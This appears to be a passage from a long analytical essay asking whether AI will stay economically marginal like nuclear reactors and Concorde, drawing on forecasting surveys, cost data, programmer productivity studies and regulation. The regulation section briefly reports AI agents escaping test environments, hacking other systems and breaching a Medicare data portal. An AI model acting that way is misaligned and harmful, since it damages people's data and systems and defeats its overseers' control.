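A few of the skeptics' reasons were about AI's future capabilities. Some thought that AI capable of causing extinction would require fundamental breakthroughs or big advances in robotics, and that developers might run out of useful training data.

Skeptics also expected limits on how widely people would use AI. Even if it could do 95% of cognitive tasks, they expected a "long tail" of important tasks to still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected businesses to adopt it slowly. Developers might build powerful AI that nobody deployed widely, because it cost too much or society decided against it. That outcome is the closest to Concorde, and the skeptics thought it about five times as likely as the concerned group did.

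Most of their reasons, however, would apply no matter how large AI's economic effect was. Skeptics thought killing everyone would be hard because people live in many remote places. They saw no compelling reason to expect an AI to pursue this, since most possible goals do not require it. They expected governments and companies to react to early signs of harm. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments that nobody had tested against real cases.

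Many skeptics reasoned that a catastrophe would require several things to go wrong. If it requires four, each with a 19% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is 0.19⁴, or 0.13%, close to the skeptics' median. Concerned participants tended to reason that survival requires several things to go right. If it requires four, each with a 95% chance, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, close to their own median. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement is over whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires several things to happen.

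### How much of the gap the precedents could explain

A simple formula shows how much work non-arrival or economic marginality would have to do:

risk = chance of arrival × chance of wide use after arrival × chance of catastrophe given wide use

The formula assumes that AI in narrow use causes no catastrophe. That is doubtful, but it favours the skeptics.

The concerned group's 20% and 88% imply that powerful AI, once it exists, has a 22.7% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the skeptics had agreed with that and doubted only that powerful AI would arrive, their figure for arrival would have been:

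0.12% / 22.7% = 0.53%

Their actual figure was 90%.

Now suppose that they accepted a 90% chance of arrival and agreed about the danger of AI in wide use, but expected it to stay marginal. Their chance of wide use would have to be:

0.12% / (90% × 22.7%) = 0.59%

They would therefore have to be more than 99% sure that powerful AI would be marginal. But they give a 20.4% chance that it arrives and is not widely deployed, which is about 23% of the cases in which it arrives.

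Together, the two explanations account for little of the gap between the groups' risk estimates. The skeptics' medians imply about a 70% chance that powerful AI will be in wide use, compared with 84% for the concerned group. That difference lowers the skeptics' risk estimate by a factor of 1.2. The remaining factor of about 140 has to come from their view of how dangerous widely used AI would be.

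Group medians can't strictly be multiplied, because the median for arrival and the median for catastrophe can come from different people. They can't strictly be added either, and the skeptics' medians for the survey's eleven mutually exclusive outcomes for 2100 sum to only 78%. But the conclusion can hold despite considerable error of this kind. At the end of the project, the most worried skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%, so the two groups' ranges did not overlap.

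The choice of participants matters more. Rosenberg and colleagues picked people who disagreed strongly, and recruited the skeptics from a larger forecasting tournament held in 2022. In that tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. The gap was only eight to one. Taking the 2023 groups' views on arrival as a baseline, superforecasters would have to put the chance of arrival at about 11% for non-arrival alone to explain that gap, or be 88% sure that AI would have little effect after arriving for marginality alone to explain it. These figures are less extreme, but still far from what the skeptics of 2023 believed.

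The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. Average growth of 4% a year in American output would not have changed the median member's view in either group, though participants spent ten minutes at most on that question. Skeptics would have learned more from an AI that swung an election on its own initiative, or from a developer trying to shut down an expensive system because it had sought power. If the skeptics had been confident because they expected AI to have little economic effect, signs of rapid growth should have worried them more.

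### What forecasters expected in 2026

The 2023 study took place just after the release of GPT-4, so its participants had seen little of what AI can now do. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveys every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

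One question used the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ten-point ranking of technologies by their impact on society. Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040.

| Level | Example | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Credit cards (level 7) | 34.5% | 30% |
| 8 | Electricity | 34% | 35% |
| 9 | Agriculture | 23% | 24% |
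| 10 | The rise of humans | 8.5% | 11% |

Superforecasters therefore give about a 65% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity within 14 years. That leaves about a third for level 7 or below. Some of these outcomes would still matter economically, since this range includes credit cards, which are used almost everywhere. Nuclear power might belong near level 7, and Concorde well below it.

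Superforecasters' estimates had also risen since the panel's first survey in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both surveys, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely was 7 in 2025 and 8 by 2026.

The superforecasters also thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive. The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the superforecasters' median forecast for the date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' forecast.

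This definition's cost limit rules out a working machine that only a government could afford, but it allows a system that costs up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. That ratio is not far from Concorde's fuel use per seat compared with a 747's. A system near the limit would count as AGI and could still lose most of the market to people. The 80% is therefore strong evidence that superforecasters expect AGI to arrive, but weaker evidence about how they expect AI to affect the economy.

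These forecasts also do not measure danger. The panel's next survey covered that subject, and forecasters answered many of its questions assuming a particular course of AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains. This made it possible to estimate part of the extra risk from rapid progress.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI will be able to do. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated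 AI progress.

The newer panel may also have been too cautious. In a spring 2026 survey, its members forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by year-end. Before the survey closed, METR, the research group that runs the benchmark, had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

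Such underestimates weaken the case that advanced AI won't arrive. They are weaker evidence about adoption, because an AI can pass a test without needing customers or permits.

### Slow effects and small effects

Skeptics who think AI will do little in the next few decades may expect a slow transformation or none at all. A forecast for a given date can't distinguish between these views. If AI has reached only level 7 by 2040, it might stay there, like nuclear power's share of electricity, or it might be where steam was in 1800, with most of its effect still to come.

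The skeptics of 2023 mostly expected AI to change things slowly. They put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI at 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% in the eight centuries after that. The concerned group's figures for the same periods were 35%, 3% and 1%. People who thought AI would always stay marginal would have no obvious reason to expect more trouble from it later.

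The best-known written case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It distinguishes inventing AI methods, developing useful products from them, and getting those products adopted. Rapid progress in methods does not guarantee rapid progress in the other two. Factory owners, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for safety to slow adoption further.

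This argument is about pace, since electricity did transform the economy. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan made that clearer in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does, and that this will set the pace of its effects. In a 2023 column, *The Boring Truth About AI*, the economist Amar Bhidé similarly expects AI to develop as most technologies have, through many small improvements and without sudden upheaval.

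Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang come closer to arguing for small effects in *Why Transformative Artificial Intelligence Is Really, Really Hard to Achieve* (2023). They contend that growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. They draw on the economist William Baumol's observation that when some industries become much more productive, their products get cheap and spending shifts to the industries that have not improved. Those industries then make up more of the economy and hold back its growth.

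A simple model shows how much this argument can support. Suppose AI makes a share *a* of all work *s* times as productive, and the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. Once workers have moved to the tasks that remain, output is multiplied by:

1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

If AI does its share of the work at almost no cost, *s* is very large and the multiple approaches 1 / (1 − a). The table shows this limit and the extra growth per year if the economy reaches it in 30 years or in 10.

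| Share of work automated | Output multiplied by | Extra growth a year over 30 years | Extra growth a year over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| 95% | 20 | 10.5% | 35% |

The first row shows a small effect, no matter how quickly it comes. In the last row, people still do 5% of the work, and output rises twentyfold. A long tail of human tasks therefore limits the effect of AI but doesn't make it small, unless the tail is most of the economy. A twentyfold rise spread over 30 years would probably not push growth above 15% in any year, so the skeptics' 2% forecast for growth above 15% is poor evidence that they expected AI to have little effect.

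Eli Dourado, an economist who writes about technology policy, made a more direct case for small effects in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023). The internet changed daily life, but productivity has grown slowly since the mid-2000s. Dourado suggests AI could follow the same path, because much of the economy is in industries such as housing, energy, transport and health care, where better software does not remove the main obstacles. An AI might design a cheaper building, but the builder would still need permission to put it up.

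This argument explains how AI could be excellent and still add little to output for a long time, but only if the obstacles stay in place. Legislators can change rules on land use or medicine, and large enough gains from AI would give them a reason to. The model has a similar weakness, because the share of work that AI can do is not fixed. Both arguments better support the view that AI's effects will be slow than the view that they will stay small.

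### Who compares AI with reactors or Concorde

Rosenberg and colleagues list some of the historical comparisons their participants used, including the Industrial Revolution, growth from earlier technologies, the extinction of other species after humans arrived, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. The list does not include nuclear reactors or Concorde.

The skeptics often compared warnings about AI with earlier warnings that had proved wrong. One skeptic cited the predicted "population bomb", the panic over Halley's Comet and the computer scare. They also mentioned nuclear technology, but as a weapon, and admitted that the question of nuclear war was still unsettled. Unlike reactors and Concorde, which give reason to doubt a boom, failed warnings are precedents for doubting a catastrophe.

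Another skeptic pointed out that books, trucks and computer chips each made it easier to produce more of the same thing, but none set off runaway growth. This too is an argument for gradual change, because all three were very useful.

Among the essayists, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on electricity and other technologies that succeeded. Dourado has the closest connection to Concorde. He ran policy for Boom Supersonic and argued for lifting the American ban on supersonic flight over land. That ban restricted Concorde itself, whereas he mostly argues that rules and other obstacles will limit the industries that might use AI.

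### The objection about picked cases

Anyone who uses reactors and Concorde as precedents has to explain the choice. Both are famous as disappointments, so they are easy to find for a writer who wants such examples. A writer with the opposite view could pick jet airliners and computer chips, which date from the same decades and spread around the world.

We can learn almost nothing from cases chosen this way about how often technologies disappoint. In a list of a hundred heavily promoted technologies, a determined writer could find two that ended up marginal whether the true share was 5% or 50%, so finding two doesn't favor the higher figure. A fair test would start with a list of technologies that experts had forecast would transform the economy, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many did. Even then, the result would depend on which forecasts were included, as the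 contrast between the 1962 and 1967 forecasts for American reactors shows.

The concerned side also picks its cases, and some of its members argued from what happened to less intelligent species after a more intelligent one appeared. One of them rechecked how often *Homo sapiens* had driven other human species to extinction, found the record less bleak than expected, and lowered their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 22.9% to 17.5%. Checking how often something happened is a better use of history than citing a single striking example, though the record of human species may not be a good guide to AI either.

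The skeptics' best reply is that their argument doesn't require reactors and Concorde to be typical. Many forecasts infer that AI will transform the economy because it works and governments and companies are spending heavily on it. One clear counterexample shows that this inference can fail, however the writer found the example. Researchers can also check whether AI faces problems like those that limited reactors and Concorde, such as rising construction costs and high fuel use, without knowing how common such problems are.

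This reply is sound, but it shows only that AI could stay marginal. If the skeptics' low estimate of the chance of catastrophe rested only on AI staying marginal, they would need to be nearly certain that it will, and historical cases cannot justify that certainty. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record. Under this rule, if all *n* past cases had the same result, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1) / (n + 2). If twenty out of twenty past technologies had stayed marginal, the chance for the next would be 95%. Reaching 99.4% would take nearly 170 marginal technologies in a row, and any fair list would include electricity, which was transformative.

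## Whether AI shares the features that held back reactors and Concorde

Nuclear power and supersonic travel stayed small for reasons that we can check against AI. These reasons involve cost, the size of each unit, how quickly builders could produce another, the quality of the substitutes, harm to third parties, room for demand to grow, and the number of uses.

### Intelligence too cheap to meter

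In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility* reports that he used the phrase again at an infrastructure conference in March 2026, but called it an old one from the energy industry "that didn't quite work". According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, he also said in that talk that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter".

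These statements are compatible because the price of a unit can fall while customers' bills rise. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year over the last few years. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost $2.50 in a year and about 6 cents in two.

To compare this with reactors, we need a learning rate, which depends on how fast cumulative use is growing. Suppose it grows tenfold a year, which is 3.32 doublings. Each doubling then multiplies the price by:

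40^(−1/3.32) = 0.33

That is a learning rate of 67%, compared with −115% for American reactors. The contrast would hold even if OpenAI's estimate were inaccurate. If the price fell only threefold a year, the learning rate would still be 28%. Better chips and algorithms probably explain much of the fall in price.

### What a cheap physics calculation saves

AI's falling price matters only if its work is useful. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and physicists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 final answers right. The whole test cost $116.28, or $2.33 per problem.

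We can treat this as a social saving, with the expert as the next best means. Someone also has to check the answers and redo the wrong ones:

saving per problem = expert's time − AI − checking − redoing wrong answers

Suppose an expert's eight-hour day costs $800 and every problem takes a full day. One answer in 50 is wrong, so redoing the wrong answers costs an average of $16 per problem, if the checker catches them.

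| Time spent checking each answer | Saving per problem |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | $682 |
| 4 hours | $382 |
| 8 hours | −$18 |

The AI's accuracy matters far more here than its price. If the AI were free, each saving would rise by only $2.33, much as free uranium would have left most of the cost of nuclear electricity in place. The open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost 75 cents per problem in the same test, but it got 23 of the 50 wrong, and redoing those would cost an average of $368 per problem.

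Checking AI's answers can be hard even for specialists. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems and found that the human solutions contained subtle errors and Astra's answers were right. A physicist using AI on a new problem has no reference solution to compare its answer with.

A computer can do much of the checking of a proof written in a formal language. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that translated the main theorems of seven research papers into such a language. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that can take much less time than checking the proof.

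The saving also depends on who would otherwise do the work. A physicist from another field might need three days, worth $2,400. If checking the AI's answer took four hours, using AI would save about $1,950 per problem. AI is worth more when the alternative is expensive, just as a reactor is worth more at a remote mine that would otherwise rely on diesel power. This holds only if the user can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

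Even so, physics calculations can't transform an economy. Saving $382 on each of a million calculations a year would total $382 million, about 0.001% of American GDP. The saving becomes large only if it extends to many kinds of work. Employees' pay makes up a little over half of American GDP. If AI saved the same 48% on a tenth of all paid work, the social saving would be about 2.5% of GDP, close to one of Fogel's lower figures for the railroads.

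That may be hard to achieve, because experts had already stated these problems clearly, and the problems had definite answers. Chandra and colleagues think people still need to choose the problems, and found that agents asked to suggest new problems tend to dwell on uninteresting details. Much office work has no definite answer, so it is harder to check.

### Whether the prices cover the costs

General Electric sold its first reactors below cost, and AI companies could be doing the same. Their flat-rate subscriptions do give heavy users a large discount. *Beyond the Library* reports paying less than $5 per problem on a subscription for a test that would have cost about $29 per problem at list prices. Chandra and colleagues paid $180 for a subscription to the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and used it for work that would have cost $683 at list prices.

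These discounts don't prove that the companies lose money, since list prices may include a wide margin and light users may subsidise heavy ones. The prices of open models are a better guide to costs, because any company with suitable chips can run one and sell access, and a company that did not develop the model has little reason to sell at a loss. These prices are low, which suggests that running AI has become cheap, though they need not cover the cost of training.

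### Why spending rises while prices fall

OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than they did in the spring. The figures below are for the median researcher, at the list prices outside customers would pay.

| 2026 | AI used per day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | Tunguz, an investor's blog |
| July | $162 | IT之家's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026) |
| Mid-August | More than $600 | Fortune (2026) |
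| November report | $2,400 | OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) |

At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $600,000 of AI in a year of 250 working days, comparable to a very good salary. If the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* continued for another year, use would reach nearly $10 million a day for each researcher, so growth has to slow. Electricity forecasters in the early 1970s went wrong by extending a much gentler trend.

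OpenAI is also an unusual customer, because it makes the product and doesn't pay list prices. Concorde's only buyers were likewise airlines owned by the governments that had paid for it. But spending has risen elsewhere too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one software company's average spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $40 per working day, more than the median OpenAI researcher used in late March.

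AI users are spending more, but they are also buying more work and giving AI harder tasks, whereas utilities paid more for the same amount of reactor capacity. Rising AI spending would still be a bad sign if the extra work were worth less than it cost. IT之家 reports that by the summer of 2026 a growing number of companies doubted whether the gains justified the bills, after some had ranked employees by how much AI they used.

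Failed attempts add to those bills. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If each attempt costs $10, a success costs about $13 for monitoring and $40 for writing code, plus the time people spend identifying the failures.

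### Large data centres and small updates

A builder who learns something from one reactor may wait six years or more to see whether it helped with the next. AI companies can apply what they learn much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. A company can put a newly trained model on all its computers within days, whereas a utility has to build every copy of a reactor from scratch.

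Training is the part of AI that most resembles reactor construction. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A company can spread that cost over all its customers, but as the cost rises it has to find more customers or charge them more.

Data centres are also large and need land, permits and power. Unlike a reactor, a data centre consists of thousands of similar machines, so its owner can start using some before the rest arrive. Delay can still be very expensive. If chips last five years, a year spent waiting for electricity costs their owner about a fifth of their value, while a reactor financed at 8% that sits idle for a year costs its owner 8% of its value in interest.

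### More code than software

The programmer studies show what happens when one stage of a job takes much less work because of AI. The company that He and colleagues studied had several hundred engineers and no limits on AI spending. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting it.

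The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers began using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with the change among colleagues in the same months. This separates the effect of AI from the effects of anything that applied to everyone, such as the new target.

Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use was associated with a 46% increase. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual level, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The researchers did not randomly assign AI use, so the most productive developers may have been the ones who used it more.

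If the estimate of 1.46 is right, about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests were extra, and the $856 monthly bill works out to $61 for each of them. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, a pull request without AI costs about $500 in labour. AI therefore looks like a bargain, if the extra pull requests are as useful as the others and cost little to review.

The company struggled with review. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Fewer human reviewers left comments. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but that figure wouldn't include changes with faults that nobody has noticed.

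*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few heavy users probably explain it.

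Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. This makes it less likely that the comparison group included people whose AI use went unrecorded, but other changes during the year could affect the result. As a check, they also applied the method to coding tools without AI.

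The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of their model, output at the next stage is:

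output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are for illustration. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. Even unlimited code adds almost nothing more. But if code and human effort both double, output doubles, whether the extra effort comes from people or from an AI that can fully replace them.

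Whether AI can take over review is therefore crucial. The company in the study by He and colleagues was already trying this, and so far the share of reversed changes has not risen. If automatic review works, the bottleneck will move to deciding what to build and finding people who want it.

There is also some evidence of that later bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and Google's Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four marketplaces they examined. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

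The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where some of the benefits may be. It is also too early to treat 30% as a permanent limit. Even a 30% rise in releases would be large for one industry if customers valued the additional software.

### AI's effects on the economy so far

More than a billion people use AI, far more than ever flew on Concorde. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reported in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Its computing capacity grew almost as fast. The 2025 revenue figure is still less than 0.1% of American GDP.

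A product can be worth far more to its users than the revenue it earns, so economists sometimes ask how much people would need to be paid to give it up. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert and superforecaster predicted that American chatbot users would ask for an average of about $450 a month to give up chatbots in 2026. This is a forecast of a survey result, and a minority of heavy users account for much of the average.

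If 100 million Americans use chatbots, $450 a month comes to $540 billion a year, or about 1.7% of GDP. Like a social saving, this sum measures the gain over the next best alternative, because people who gave up chatbots could still search the web or ask a friend. Experiments in 2019 put the value of search engines at $17,530 a year per person, more than three times the forecast for AI, although the methods differed. Search engines did not cause a visible boom in output, so a high value to users is weak evidence that AI will cause one.

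*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites an early survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. The survey came before most of the agents described above, so it is weak evidence of what companies gain from AI now.

The evidence on jobs is also inconclusive. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so these layoffs were about 0.3% of all dismissals over that period.

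Counting layoffs could miss most of AI's effect on jobs if companies use it to avoid hiring. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). They attribute the gap to people companies never hired and name AI as a possible cause. The estimate depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued, and high interest rates or overhiring in 2021 and 2022 could also explain a shortfall.

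### Uses for AI and room for demand

A reactor makes electricity and a supersonic airliner saves time on long flights, but AI has many more uses. Baily and colleagues compare it with three older inventions to show why this matters. The light bulb raised productivity while people adopted it, but the growth stopped once every workplace had electric light. The dynamo, which generates electricity, led engineers to invent new machines and reorganise factories, so its benefits kept growing. The microscope improved research.

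"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" concludes that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. The physics test supports the comparison with the microscope, and the wide range of tasks it can do supports the comparison with the dynamo. A useful research tool can still affect the economy slowly, because companies have to turn discoveries into products.

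Demand has also spread beyond programmers. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The number of active users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, growing fastest among people outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These figures don't measure what users gain from Codex, and the researchers worked for OpenAI or had contracts with it.

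OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that better AI makes more work worth doing, such as fixing a process that once needed too much of a specialist's time. Concorde could not create demand in the same way, because a faster flight did not give most people a new reason to cross the Atlantic. The argument has limits, though, because people have only so much time to use new apps, and in the app data, a larger supply of apps did not lead to more use.

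AI companies could also build too many data centres, even if people use much more AI every year, just as utilities ordered too many power stations before 1973. That would be a disaster for some investors, but it would not make AI a marginal technology.

### Harm to outsiders and the law

AI can harm people who never chose to use it, as reactors and sonic booms did. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. Such incidents give governments a reason to act before AI has caused a disaster.

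The European Union has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue an exemption for research protects such testing.

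The US Federal Trade Commission is using its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices to investigate AI safety. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety and privacy from both companies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs models.

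A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November goes much further, asking the court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs, Public Citizen and other nonprofits, rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

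Trade controls already restrict some companies. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably, but other companies can still sell AI.

None of these measures closely resembles the ban on supersonic flight over land. That ban covered every civil aircraft, whether or not a particular flight had hurt anyone, and Concorde's makers had no practical way to remove the boom. The Commission could also close a large market by restricting sales, but it would have to act against a particular model, and the company might be able to fix the fault or offer a different version.

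The lawsuit is a closer match in scope, since it seeks to stop a whole class of development. Even if it succeeded, people could presumably keep using existing models. Those models can do a lot of work that companies have not yet given them, so AI's economic effect could continue to grow for years.

Rules on particular occupations are closer in practice to the ban on supersonic flight over land. If only a licensed doctor may prescribe a drug, an AI that chooses the right drug still needs a doctor to prescribe it, much as Concorde had to slow down before reaching land. Such rules could keep AI out of valuable parts of the economy, but they vary between countries and professions, and AI has many other markets.

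Regulation could also make AI more expensive gradually, as it did reactors. Regulators could demand more tests after each incident and rarely withdraw a requirement. AI companies could probably bear the cost more easily than reactor builders did, because they can often make a required change in the next version of a model, without tearing out finished concrete. Slow approval of each new version would remove much of that advantage.

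### Which features match

The table gives a judgement on each feature as of early December 2026.

| Feature | Reactors and Concorde | AI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost over time | Reactor costs rose; Concorde used far more fuel per seat than its rival | The price of a fixed ability is falling fast | No |
| Size and speed of repetition | Years between versions; few units | Months between versions; large data centres | Mostly no |
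| Quality of the substitute | Coal power and subsonic jets were good and cheap | Skilled people are expensive, but often still have to check the work | Undecided |
| Harm to outsiders | Led to costly rules and the overland ban | Has led to investigations and lawsuits, but no general ban | Yes for the harm; undecided for the rules |
| Room for demand | Less than planners expected | Use is growing fast, but total use of new apps is flat | Undecided |
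| Number of uses | One main use each | Many | No |

AI lacks some important features that held back reactors and Concorde. Rising costs and large units stopped reactor builders from improving their product cheaply, and a narrow market left Concorde with few buyers. These problems aren't reasons to expect AI to stay marginal unless its prices stop falling or turn out to have been far below cost.

The better argument that AI will stay marginal is that it makes only part of a job cheap, just as uranium lowered only the fuel cost of electricity. The programmer studies are evidence for this, and the physics example shows how a full day of checking can cancel the saving from a $2.33 calculation. It is still unclear how much of that checking AI can take over. Knowing this would settle much of what the table leaves open about substitutes and demand.

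## Whether a technology of small economic weight can still be dangerous

AI could cause a catastrophe even if it turns out to matter little to the economy. Nuclear fission is the clearest precedent. Reactors remained a minority source of electricity, but nuclear weapons made it possible for a few people to kill millions within hours.

Fission was deadly before it had any commercial value. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) reports in *Premeditated* (2026) that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed over 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Nearly a decade passed before a power station supplied the public with electricity from fission.

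### What nuclear weapons cost

ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025. That was about 0.1% of that year's world output, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts at $118,176 billion at market exchange rates (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026).

ICAN campaigns against nuclear weapons, and some of its estimates are rough. China publishes no reliable figure for its spending on them, so ICAN assumes they take 4% of the country's military spending, or $13.5 billion. Even if the true share were 12%, the world total would rise only to about $146 billion, or 0.12% of world output.

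The money pays for about 12,187 weapons, or roughly $10 million per weapon per year. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them are on ballistic missiles at high alert, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *World nuclear forces* (2026).

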